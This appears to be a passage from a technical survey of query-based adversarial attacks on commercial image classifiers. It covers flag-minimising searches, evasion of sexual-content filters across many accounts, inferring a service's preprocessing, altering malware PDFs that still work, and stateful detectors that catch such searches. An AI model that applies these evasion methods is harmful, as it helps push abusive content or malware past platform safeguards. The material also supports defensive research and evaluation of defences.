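A paying customer can therefore finish even a long search in an afternoon. These times apply only if the program always has another query ready, and not every program does. HopSkipJump can send all the probes of one iteration at once, because none of them depends on the answer to another. Bisection needs each answer to choose the next point, so its speed also depends on how quickly the service responds.

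Social networks can be much slower to test. X allowed 2,400 posts a day from one account, according to the rules Debenedetti and colleagues consulted in October 2023. At that rate, 50,000 queries take about three weeks. A tester can shorten this by spreading the queries over several accounts.

### Flagged queries

Fees and rate limits usually treat all queries alike, but suspensions depend on how many are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of a search as

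cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries and Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags. The base cost c₀ applies to every query and covers things like fees, bandwidth and waiting. The extra cost c_flagged applies only to flagged queries. If a service charges a flat fee and doesn't punish flags, c_flagged is zero and the tester should send as few queries as possible. If suspension is the main worry, c_flagged is much larger than c₀, and the tester may do better with a search that sends more queries but gets fewer flags.

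The published label-only programs minimise only Q_total. In the ResNet-50 tests from the previous section, Debenedetti and colleagues also counted how many of each program's queries received the original label, which is treated here as a flag.

| Program | Distance to reach | Median flagged queries | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 3,843 | 84% |
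| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of each program's queries were flagged, because the programs search close to the boundary, where about half the points lie on the flagged side.

Programs that use scores would do even worse on a filter, because they usually stay on the flagged side until they succeed. Transfer from a ready-made surrogate causes no flags during the search, although a failed attempt is flagged. Training a surrogate on the target's answers doesn't avoid flags, because the surrogate has to learn from flagged examples too.

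When each query is expensive, a program can also use more computation to choose it. In 2017, Suya and colleagues tested spam filters using *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model of the filter's scores from all earlier answers and uses it to pick the most promising next query. Against a small neural network, with a tight limit on changes to the email, the method needed an average of 16 queries, compared with over 400 for random search. The filter returned scores and used only 55 numerical features per email. Suya and colleagues warn that the method typically gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, so it may not work on photographs.

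### The egg-dropping problem

Bisection is the quickest way to find the boundary along a line, but it can cause many flags. On the toy filter, the first bisection took eight queries. The first passed and the other seven were blocked, because the boundary happened to lie right next to the first point. A *line search* would instead have started at the harmless picture and moved towards the original in steps of 1/256 of the distance. It would have taken 129 queries, but the filter would have blocked only the last one.

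Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this is a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With plenty of eggs, it is quickest to start in the middle and keep halving the range. With only one egg, the only safe method is to start on the first floor and go up one at a time until the egg breaks. Here each floor is a point between the harmless picture and the original, and each broken egg is a flag.

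With two eggs, the person can compromise by dividing the building into about √N groups of √N floors. They drop the first egg from the top of each group until it breaks, then use the second egg to try the floors of that group one by one. This takes at most about 2√N drops. The table compares the methods for 1,000 steps, assuming the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere along the line.

| Method | Average queries | Flagged queries |
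|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | about 5 |
| Line search in two stages | about 32 | 2 |
| Single line search | about 500 | 1 |

Under the cost formula, the two-stage search costs less than bisection when a flag costs more than about seven base queries, because it adds 22 queries and avoids three flags. Switching to a single line search adds another 468 queries and avoids one more flag, so it costs less than the two-stage search only when a flag costs more than about 470 base queries.

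The saving applies only when a program measures a distance. A single check in a new direction can't be made safer this way, because that would require the boundary's location, which the check is meant to find. RayS benefits a lot because it uses 64% of its queries to measure distances, while HopSkipJump benefits little because it uses over 90% of its queries on single checks.

### A test on a commercial image detector

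Debenedetti and colleagues built a version of RayS with line searches. Whenever the program finds a better direction, it starts from a point already known to pass and steps towards the original until the classifier flags a query or the distance has shrunk by 10%. Stopping at 10% often avoids a flag. On ResNet-50, this version reduced the median number of flags from 244 to 103.

A version of RayS with two-stage line searches and early stopping caused 44% fewer flags than the original and sent 8% fewer unflagged queries. It is therefore better than the original however heavily the tester weighs flags against unflagged queries.

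The researchers tried the version with single line searches on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another detector had confidently labelled unsafe. The commercial detector rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they treated a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag. They measured how many queries each program needed to reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, a noticeable change that leaves the content recognisable.

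| Program | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 |
| RayS with line searches | 311 | 79 |

The new version sends 86 more queries and causes 93 fewer flags. It is cheaper when

311c₀ + 79c_flagged < 225c₀ + 172c_flagged,

which means that c_flagged has to be more than 86/93, or about 0.92, of c₀. A flag only has to make a query about twice as expensive as usual. (The paper also gives the increase in total queries as 21%, which doesn't match these counts. With that figure, the break-even would be about 0.5.)

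The provider of this detector charges the same for every query and expects customers to send unsafe pictures, so the original RayS costs less to run on it. The flags would matter if a social network used the same detector to moderate uploads. To estimate the effect, Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's published rules as of October 2023, which barred an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If the tester switches accounts after every seven flags, the original RayS needs 25 accounts for one picture and the new version needs 12. If the tester switches after every ten, they need 18 and eight.

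The test didn't put any accounts at risk, so these numbers depend on assumptions about how the platform enforces its rules. The platform might not count every blocked upload as a violation, or it might act sooner than its public rules suggest. The estimate also uses medians, so the harder half of the pictures would need more accounts. A tester who changes accounts keeps the search's progress, because the program retains its current candidate and the filter's boundary doesn't change.

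### When avoiding flags costs too much

Line searches worked well for RayS but were much less practical for programs that minimise the ℓ2 distance. Debenedetti and colleagues report that their versions of these programs need roughly 350 to 1,420 times as many unflagged queries as the originals.

Debenedetti and colleagues' best ℓ2 program combines HopSkipJump with OPT's method for estimating a direction. OPT was the slowest program in the earlier comparison because it measures many distances, but with a line search, each measurement causes only one flag and gives far more information than a single check. Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that OPT's estimator needs on the order of T²/d flags in T steps, compared with T²d for the estimators in Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. For a photograph, these bounds differ by a factor of over 20 billion. In the experiment, the combined program caused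 only 1.56 times fewer flags than HopSkipJump, so the bounds are a poor guide to the size of the practical gain.

On ResNet-50, that means about 610 flags instead of 953, but unflagged queries rise from about 800 to 1,130,000. The program sends about 3,300 extra queries for every flag it avoids, so it is useful only if avoiding a flag is worth more than that many queries. One picture would take 31 hours at ten queries a second and cost $1,400 to $2,000 at the prices Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid.

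Two-stage line searches need far fewer queries than this, but none of the ℓ2 programs that used them caused fewer flags than ordinary HopSkipJump. So a tester who wants fewer flags than HopSkipJump from these methods has to accept the huge increase in queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of a flag on social networks at 1,000 to 10,000 base queries, assuming that new accounts are the main expense and that the search shouldn't take more than a few days. Whether a figure of 3,300 is realistic depends on how patient the tester is. Suppose that X suspends an account after ten violations. An account that lasts one day can make 2,400 posts, or 240 for each flag. To reach 3,300 posts for each flag, the tester would have to use each account for about two weeks.

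*Rewriting the Budget* gives an example in which counting only flagged queries underestimates the time or accounts a search needs. The search sends a million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones. If each account allows ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. But at a limit of 2,400 posts a day, the unflagged queries would take over a year on one account. A tester who opened a new account each time they reached the daily limit would need about 400.

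### Searching when flags have any price

*Rewriting the Budget*, a 2025 preprint, appeared at a conference the following year as *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026). Its method adjusts the search to the extra cost of a flagged query, instead of ignoring that cost or counting only flagged queries. The paper sets the cost of an unflagged query at 1 and the total cost of a flagged query at r, which is (c₀ + c_flagged)/c₀ in the notation of the earlier formula.

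The first change replaces the midpoint in bisection with a point 1/(r + 1) of the way from the passing end towards the flagged end. With r = 1, this is ordinary bisection. With r = 9, the point is one-tenth of the way along and has a 90% chance of passing if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere. As r grows, the steps shorten and the method turns into a line search. In a test on 100 pictures with r = 1,000, *Rewriting the Budget* found that ordinary bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as the new method, counting only the queries used to find the boundary along a line.

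The second change is to the random probes that HopSkipJump uses to estimate a direction. If the probes are centred on the boundary, about half of them are flagged. Salmani and colleagues move the centre a little way into the passing region, so that fewer are flagged. Each flagged probe is then more informative and gets more weight. If a share p of the probes pass, each passing probe gets a weight of 1 − p and each flagged probe gets −p. Apart from a factor of two, these are the same weights that HopSkipJump gets when it subtracts the average answer.

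We can calculate how many extra probes this takes by again assuming a flat boundary and normally distributed probes. For an estimate of a given quality, the number of probes is proportional to

p(1 − p)/φ(z)²

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z is the value below which a share p of that distribution lies. The table shows what it takes to match 100 probes centred on the boundary.

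| Share of probes that pass | Probes needed | Flagged probes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 186 | 19 |
| 99% | 887 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 5,600 | 6 |

Using less than twice as many probes avoids more than 60% of the flags. This takes far fewer extra queries per avoided flag than the previous method, which needed thousands, although the returns diminish quickly after that. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the best share of unflagged probes is about 99.6%, and the estimate then costs about 18% of what it would cost at the boundary. In practice, the program also has to guess the angle at which the line from the original meets the boundary, because that angle determines how far to move the centre. A bad guess would reduce the saving.

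*Rewriting the Budget* reports the effect of both changes on four label-only programs. SurFree searches along curves in randomly chosen planes and doesn't estimate a direction, so only the first change applies to it. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat at each step, and CGBA combines a direction estimate with a curved search. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original across 500 pictures on ViT-B/32, an ImageNet classifier.

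| Program | r = 2, budget 10,000: original | r = 2, budget 10,000: adapted | r = 1,000, budget 250,000: original | r = 1,000, budget 250,000: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 2.9 | 2.4 | 16.1 | 6.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 18.3 | 2.7 | 22.5 | 10.7 |
| GeoDA | 2.7 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| CGBA | 1.6 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 5.6 |

With r = 1,000, a budget of 250,000 allows at most 250 flagged queries. A program that gets flagged half the time can then send only about 500 queries, which explains the large distances in the fourth column. The adapted programs got 42% to 61% closer to the original on the same budget. When a flagged query cost only twice as much as an unflagged one, three of the programs improved much less, as expected. But HopSkipJump's distance fell from 18.3 to 2.7, far more than such a small difference in cost can explain. The two versions probably differed in some other way, such as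 the size of the space they searched.

According to the conference paper's abstract, the method reduces the size of the perturbation by up to 40% in some settings. This figure describes perturbation size and is easily misread as a saving in cost, although the saving could be similar. In the untargeted tests of Sign-OPT described earlier, halving the distance took about twice as many queries. If the same holds here, a 40% smaller perturbation is worth roughly a 40% saving in cost.

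The preprint also compares the four adapted programs with Debenedetti and colleagues' flag-avoiding version of HopSkipJump, using ResNet-50. All four did better when a flagged query counted 10,000 or 100,000 times as much as an unflagged one, and even when only flagged queries counted, the case the earlier program was designed for. These tests all used research models, and nobody has shown the same saving on a commercial service.

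### Rating a defence by the flags it forces

The cost formula is also useful to operators. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rating a defence by the number of flagged queries a tester needs before an attack works. An operator can compare this number with the number of flags it tolerates from one account. If the median search causes 100 flags and the operator closes each account after ten flags, a typical attack uses up ten accounts. A rating of 5,000 total queries is less informative, because some of those queries may cost the tester almost nothing.

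The rating depends on the program used in the test. The original RayS causes 244 flags on ResNet-50 and the version with line searches causes 103, so ResNet-50 looks more than twice as strong when tested with the original. An operator who tests only with standard programs will therefore overestimate the protection. The rating also depends on the permitted perturbation size, because a search that can stop at a larger distance causes fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can calculate the cost with their own prices.

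The rating doesn't cover transfer attacks, which can succeed without any flags. It also doesn't account for operators who compare queries with one another, which can reveal a line search because it sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

An operator can make an attack more expensive by making the classifier harder to fool, so that the attack triggers more flags, or by punishing each flag more severely. Stricter punishment is easier to introduce, but it also affects honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, someone who uploads 1,000 holiday photographs will get about ten flags. Under Meta's 2023 rules, ten violations were enough for a 30-day ban on posting.

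## What changes when the target is a real service

A research model classifies exactly the numbers the program sends, gives the same answer every time and has a known list of labels. A commercial service may shrink or compress the picture first, return only a few labels, give different answers for the same picture, or switch to a new model halfway through a search. These differences make the answers less informative, so query counts from research models probably underestimate the number needed for most services.

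### Resizing, cropping and compression

Most image classifiers work on images of one size, so a service has to convert the images its customers upload. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this conversion, called *preprocessing*, hinders a label-only search. They put different kinds of preprocessing in front of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, and tuned each search program's settings for each kind. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance between the original image and the one HopSkipJump found in untargeted tests, first for the ordinary program and then for a version adapted to the preprocessing.

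| Preprocessing | Ordinary program | Adapted program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by dropping pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by blending pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round each colour value to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The service crops or drops some pixels before they reach the classifier, but the ordinary program changes them as much as the others. These changes add to the distance without affecting the answer, which explains the first two losses. If the program spreads its changes evenly, the distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and so in proportion to the side of the picture. Cropping should then increase the distance by a factor of 256/224, or 1.14, and dropping pixels by 1,024/224, or 4.6. The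 measured factors are 1.17 and 4.6.

The useless pixels also make it harder to estimate a direction. A picture with 1,024 pixels a side has 3,145,728 colour values instead of 150,528, so an estimate of the same quality takes about 21 times as many probes by the cosine formula given earlier. A longer search didn't make up for this. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the ordinary version never reached as small a distance as the adapted one.

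A tester who knows that the service crops or shrinks pictures can avoid most of the damage. The tester shrinks the original to the classifier's size, runs an ordinary search on the small picture, and then calculates the smallest change to the full-size original that makes it shrink to the picture the search found. This works because the service does not alter a picture that is already the right size.

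Rounding and compression need a different approach because their output changes in jumps. The adapted program rounds or compresses each probe before sending it, and bases its estimate on the part of the change that remains afterward.

The adapted program got closer to the original against rounding and JPEG compression than it did with no preprocessing. This is probably because rounding can magnify a change as well as erase it. If a value is just below a rounding threshold, a tiny increase reaches the classifier as a full step. An operator therefore can't rely on compression to stop a tester who knows about it.

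The adapted program works less well when a service combines several preprocessing steps, as most do. In targeted tests with QEBA, the average distance was 19.1 without preprocessing. With shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression together, it was 283.1 for the ordinary program and 153.7 for the adapted one, which is still about eight times the distance without preprocessing. Adapted attacks work as well as attacks on the model alone only in the simpler cases, not in general as the paper's abstract claims.

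### Working out the preprocessing

An outsider usually has to discover the preprocessing by querying the service. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking:

1. Use bisection to find two pictures that get different labels although they differ by one level in one pixel. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess the preprocessing, for instance "shrinks to 224 pixels by blending".
3. Alter both pictures in a way that this preprocessing would erase completely.
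4. Send both. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so neither label changes. If it is wrong, the alterations get through, and at least one label will probably change because both pictures lie right at the boundary.

The program repeats the check until the risk of accepting a wrong guess is below 1%. The researchers tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, picking ten at random for each experiment.

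| What the tester has to find | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Shrinking to one of the common sizes | 49 |
| Cropping by any amount | 52 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |
| Shrinking to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The tester makes these queries once per service, and Sitawarin and colleagues say on a conference poster that they are usually fewer than a single adversarial example requires. On a content filter, however, one picture of each pair is blocked, so about half of the queries would be flagged. A search of 632 queries would then cause roughly 300 flags, more than RayS caused in its median search for an adversarial example on ResNet-50.

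Hugging Face publishes the preprocessing of most of its models, so the researchers could check their guesses. A company that keeps its preprocessing secret may use a step that isn't on the tester's list, in which case none of the tester's guesses will be right.

A search through the service automatically accounts for the service's own preprocessing, but the result can still fail if someone converts the picture again afterwards. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found that smoothing and JPEG filtering made most attacks ineffective, because programs such as the Boundary Attack stop as soon as the label changes and leave the picture just past the boundary. The same filters did little against SimBA. A tester can guard against later conversion by moving the picture further past the boundary, though this makes the change more visible.

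### Whole pixel values

Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary picture file, which wastes most of a precise bisection, can also make probes useless. Suppose that a candidate of 224 by 224 pixels consists of whole levels, and that the program adds a random probe of length 0.1, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Spread over 150,528 values, the probe changes each one by about

0.1/√150,528 ≈ 0.00026,

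while one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Every value rounds back to where it was, so the service receives the same picture again and returns the same answer. A hundred such probes cost a hundred queries and reveal nothing about the direction.

A probe of length 1 would still change nearly half of the values after rounding. But longer probes give a poorer estimate where the boundary curves, so the tester has to balance that error against the effect of rounding. Rounding each probe locally lets the tester drop duplicates before paying to query them.

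### Partial lists of labels

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* shows how much harder testing becomes when the classifier returns less information. The researchers ran targeted tests on one laboratory classifier with three kinds of feedback, allowing each colour value to change by up to 5% of its range.

| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
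| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Newer label-only programs need far fewer queries, so the last figure is mainly of historical interest. The second figure comes from conditions closer to those of someone testing Google Cloud Vision in 2018. Testing that service was more complicated, though, because it didn't publish its full list of labels, the number of labels it returned varied from picture to picture, and its confidence scores didn't behave like probabilities.

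A targeted search on such a service can follow the target label only while that label stays on the list. When the researchers turned a picture of a dog into one of skiers, their program checked after each move whether "dog" was still listed. If it wasn't, the program tried a shorter move, which took another query. If even very short moves failed, it temporarily let the picture differ more from the skiers, which lost some progress.

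### Answers that vary and models that change

A service might give different answers to the same picture because it adds random noise to its inputs or runs two versions of a model side by side. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which a small amount of noise impeded all the query-based attacks of the time.

Bisection is especially vulnerable to wrong answers, because a single one makes the program discard the half that contains the boundary. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all the answers in an eight-query bisection are right only 43% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93%, but uses 40 queries instead of eight.

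Estimating a direction from many probes is more forgiving, because the errors partly cancel. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the useful part of the sum shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the program needs

1/(1 − 2e)²

times as many probes. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of the answers are wrong, but 25 times as many when 40% are. Label-only programs put their probes very close to the boundary, where a little noise can turn the answer into almost a coin toss.

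An operator can also replace the model without announcing it, which moves the boundary and may block a candidate that used to pass. Checking the candidate again takes one query. If the boundary has moved only slightly, a short bisection may be enough to find it again, but after a larger change the tester may have to start over. Long searches are the most likely to be affected, especially those that a social network's posting limit stretches over weeks.

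### Trials on commercial services

The 2018 attack on Google Cloud Vision is still widely cited, but the paper shows only one picture. The researchers let every colour value change by up to 10% of its range, twice their laboratory limit, and the service labelled the altered picture of skiers "dog" with 91% confidence. They report neither a success rate nor a number of queries for this service, though a later paper's estimate of 20,000 queries for one picture suggests roughly how many such an attack needs. The trial shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial classifier was possible, but not how often one would work.

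Some other early trials are less realistic than they sound. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* points out that a well-known attack on the Google Cloud Prediction API targeted a service that trains a model on the customer's own data. Google hosted the classifier, but the testers had supplied the training data, which consisted of small datasets such as handwritten digits. The same paper describes an attack on Clarifai that used only transfer from ImageNet models, and just 18% of its targeted images worked.

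More recently, Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack's advantage over earlier label-only programs also held on commercial services.

Fees help to keep such trials small. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Programs that make very precise changes can be particularly expensive. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries eight colour changes for every pixel, starting with the pixels that a surrogate ranks as most important. One pass takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture, but would take 401,408 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which would cost over $960 at Clarifai's old price. The program can stop early if the surrogate has ranked the pixels well.

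### How much fails without any search

A tester may not need an adaptive search. In July 2026, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (*Old Tricks, New Models*, 2026) audited three commercial services that detect unsafe images: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation. They first sent each service 1,000 unaltered pornographic pictures. Amazon flagged 962, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. They then applied simple changes that anyone can make with a standard image library, and counted how many of the flagged pictures each service classified as safe.

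| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Colours inverted | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Random black and white specks | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

For the specks, the researchers used the strongest tested setting that kept a standard similarity measure at 0.6 or more, where 1 means identical. They could calculate similarity on their own computer, so none of the four changes depends on the service's answers. Specks alone got between 30% and 46% of the flagged pictures through, with one query per picture.

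At those rates, a tester with many pictures sends two or three for every one that gets through, and causes one or two flags. On the commercial image detector from the previous section, the flag-saving version of RayS used 311 queries and caused 79 flags for a typical picture. These figures come from different detectors and pictures, but the gap is large enough that a search is probably wasted effort for someone who wants to get any picture from a large collection past a filter and doesn't mind obvious damage. A search is useful when one particular picture has to get through or when the change has to be hard to see.

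Alecci and colleagues also tried a very simple search on OpenAI's service, distorting each flagged picture more and more until the service classified it as safe. Random noise eventually worked on every picture, specks on 99.6%, and two kinds of blur on 86% and 89%. The test put no limit on the distortion, so some pictures may have become unrecognisable, in which case "safe" would be a reasonable answer.

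OpenAI's service did worse on other kinds of content. Inverting the colours changed its decision from unsafe to safe for 34.7% of flagged pictures in a collection covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, and for 21.5% in a collection of memes, many of them hateful. Some of these pictures may have been borderline, so that almost any change could have altered the decision. The audit doesn't count changes from safe to unsafe, which would help show whether the service is biased towards passing altered pictures or is just unstable, with decisions changing equally often in both directions.

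The results also depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. They counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any moderation label, or if Google rated at least one category "likely" or higher. A platform that uses the same services with other thresholds would get different rates.

The audit used about 600,000 queries, far more than most trials, but the researchers ran the larger tests only on OpenAI's service because it is the only free one. Sending thousands of unsafe pictures to these services is normal use, as it was with the earlier image detector, so the audit shows how well the classifiers recognise altered pictures, but not how far a tester would get on a platform that penalises users for flagged content.

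Its figures will also go out of date. The tested version of OpenAI's service is called "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can presumably keep that name when it changes the model, so someone who repeats the test next year may be testing a different classifier.

### Files that must still work

A small distance doesn't guarantee that altered malware still works, so Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) built a separate check for this into their search. Their paper, *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, tested two detectors of malicious PDF files, PDFrate and Hidost, which both judge a file mainly by its structure.

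Their program makes randomly altered copies of a malicious file that the detector recognises. It sends each copy to the detector, which returns a score, and to a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual machine that opens the file in a PDF reader and records what happens. The program discards copies that no longer behave like the original, keeps the most promising of the rest and alters them again. It stops when a working copy passes the detector or after 20 rounds. With 48 copies per round, the detector scores at most about 960 copies per original file.

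For each of the 500 files and each detector, the program found a working copy that passed. This took about a week on one desktop computer for PDFrate. The work got easier because a series of changes that had worked on one file often worked on others, and 72 such series were enough for all 500 files. These series resemble the universal alterations described earlier, although some worked on far more files than others.

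Hidost's result is more striking because its developers had designed it to resist evasion. They had tested it with what they called, evidently wrongly, the strongest conceivable attack of its kind, which increased the number of missed files from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000.

The result depended on the sandbox. The researchers also considered a tool that looks for malicious code without checking whether the code runs, but it would have accepted many broken files, since random changes often stop the code from running. Their sandbox compared the internet addresses that each copy tried to contact with those contacted by the original. This check wasn't perfectly reliable, because the same file didn't always give the same result. When they ran each original file ten times, the most common result appeared in 95% of runs on average, but in only half of the runs for the least consistent files. The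 check was also slow, so on a local detector the sandbox probably took more time than the queries.

The 500 files are less than 5% of the archive they came from. Most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, which the check needed. A criminal who knows what a file is meant to do could build a check for it, so this selection probably doesn't explain the high success rate. Hidost had detected only 502 of the 1,384 files that reached the final stage of selection, so almost two-thirds of them would have got past it unaltered.

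The test is less realistic in other ways. PDFrate was available as an online service, and *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* reports that it returned an estimated probability that a file was malicious. But Xu, Qi and Evans didn't want to flood the service with automatically generated malware, so they used a copy on their own computer. They faced no rate limits or account bans, and they assumed that the operator wouldn't adapt the detector to the files they sent. Their program also needed scores, which many detectors don't return.

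*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) aimed to remove the need for scores, using the same 500 files. Its program keeps altering a file at random and counts the steps until the detector accepts it and the steps until its malicious behaviour stops. A file is promising if the first count is low and the second is high. Like the distance to the boundary in OPT, this method turns yes-or-no answers into a number that the program can improve, but here every step also needs a run in the sandbox.

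## How operators notice and stop a test

A search program sends many versions of one picture, most of them only slightly different. Li, Shan and colleagues (*Blacklight*, 2020) ran three search programs on ImageNet and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs. Many of the queries also lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier's two highest scores are almost equal. Honest customers rarely send such queries, so an operator who records past queries can often recognise a search while it is running.

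An operator can check how close an account's queries are to the decision boundary by counting how often its pictures get two nearly equal top scores. This sign is less useful than similarity between queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that a tester who has reached the boundary is already close to success, and could finish from another account or on a surrogate model. Most detectors therefore look for similar queries.

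### How a detector compares queries

Stateful detectors differ in what they store and compare, but most follow these steps:

1. Reduce the new query to a *fingerprint*, a short code that changes little when the picture changes little.
2. Compare it with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries.
3. Raise an alarm if it is too similar to them.
4. Store the new fingerprint.
5. After an alarm, reject the query or ban the account.

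The classifier flags a picture for its content, while the detector raises an alarm because the picture resembles earlier ones. A line search therefore causes few flags but can set off many alarms.

Fingerprints make the comparison fast enough to use. Without them, Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel. Fingerprints also mean the operator doesn't have to keep copies of its customers' pictures.

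### One record per account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first detector of this kind. A neural network turns each CIFAR-10 picture into 256 numbers, and it is trained to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy. The detector keeps a separate record for each account. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from that account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account and the detector clears the record. The researchers chose the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm.

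Chen and colleagues ran two label-only programs against the detector. The Boundary Attack used an average of 14,720 queries per picture and set off 288 alarms, while a version of NES used 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries. Both programs set off alarms at almost exactly that rate, so the detector caught them about as often as it could. A tester who lost an account at each alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts for one picture. Chen and colleagues also modified the searches to disguise the similarity between queries. The most effective version succeeded on 76% of pictures and set off 97 alarms per success.

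Keeping a record of each customer's queries for 100 hours costs little. Each query takes 512 bytes, so a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month at 2019 prices. A tester who wanted to avoid all 97 alarms on a single account would have to wait for the record to expire each time, which would take over a year.

If the operator closes an account as soon as it detects the test, the tester learns which query exposed the search. The operator can hide which query it was by closing accounts only at preset query counts, each 10% higher than the last. The tester then gets up to 10% more queries from each account, which would reduce the accounts needed from 97 to about 88.

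Faster search programs can finish before reaching the 51 queries this detector needs to raise an alarm. DPAttack's median on ResNet-50 was 39 queries, so more than half of its successful searches there would have ended too early to be detected. An operator could compare each query with fewer neighbours, but would then need a stricter definition of "similar" to keep false alarms at 0.1%.

### One store for all accounts

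If the operator closes one account, a tester with several can continue on another. Blacklight therefore compares each query with earlier queries from all users.

Blacklight first rounds a picture's colour values to steps of 50, which erases most small changes. It then puts all the values in one row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet. From each run it computes a *hash*, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs. Blacklight sorts their hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint. A small change affects only the runs that contain it, so most of the 50 hashes usually stay the same. If more than 25 match those of an earlier picture, Blacklight raises an alarm. It includes a secret number in every hash so that outsiders can't calculate the fingerprints.

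Li, Shan and colleagues tested the detector Blacklight against five search programs on four image collections. It detected every search, usually after two to seven queries, although it needed 19 to 48 to detect the Boundary Attack. It caught 62% to 95% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 95% of the other programs' queries. When Blacklight rejected every query it caught, no search succeeded within 100,000 queries. Some of these searches rarely succeeded within that limit even without a detector.

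The researchers also ran the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. It caught less than 2% of the queries, and testers who continued from new accounts succeeded on 78% to 100% of pictures. But that design can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries, so it can never catch more than just under 2%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well each detector recognises similar pictures. It mainly shows that the older design depends on accounts being hard to replace.

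A Blacklight fingerprint takes about 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need roughly two gigabytes of storage. The operator can delete old fingerprints every day. A tester could wait for each deletion and then resume, but the fastest of the five programs would need an average of 1,092 deletions to finish testing one CIFAR-10 picture, which would take about three years at one deletion a day.

Comparing everyone's queries could cause false alarms on a social network, where thousands of people post the same joke or news photograph. Identical copies have identical fingerprints, so Blacklight, as described, would flag every copy after the first. The operator could let exact copies through, because repeating a query usually reveals nothing new, but many reposted pictures have been cropped or compressed again, so this exception would not cover them.

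### Patterns across a whole sequence

Two later detectors examine how queries are connected. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Queries from honest users form small, scattered groups, while a search forms a large tree because it repeatedly probes around one candidate and then moves to another. The detector adds up the similarities in each group and flags groups with unusually high totals. A neural network trained on both kinds of group then checks the shape of any flagged group with more than 15 queries.

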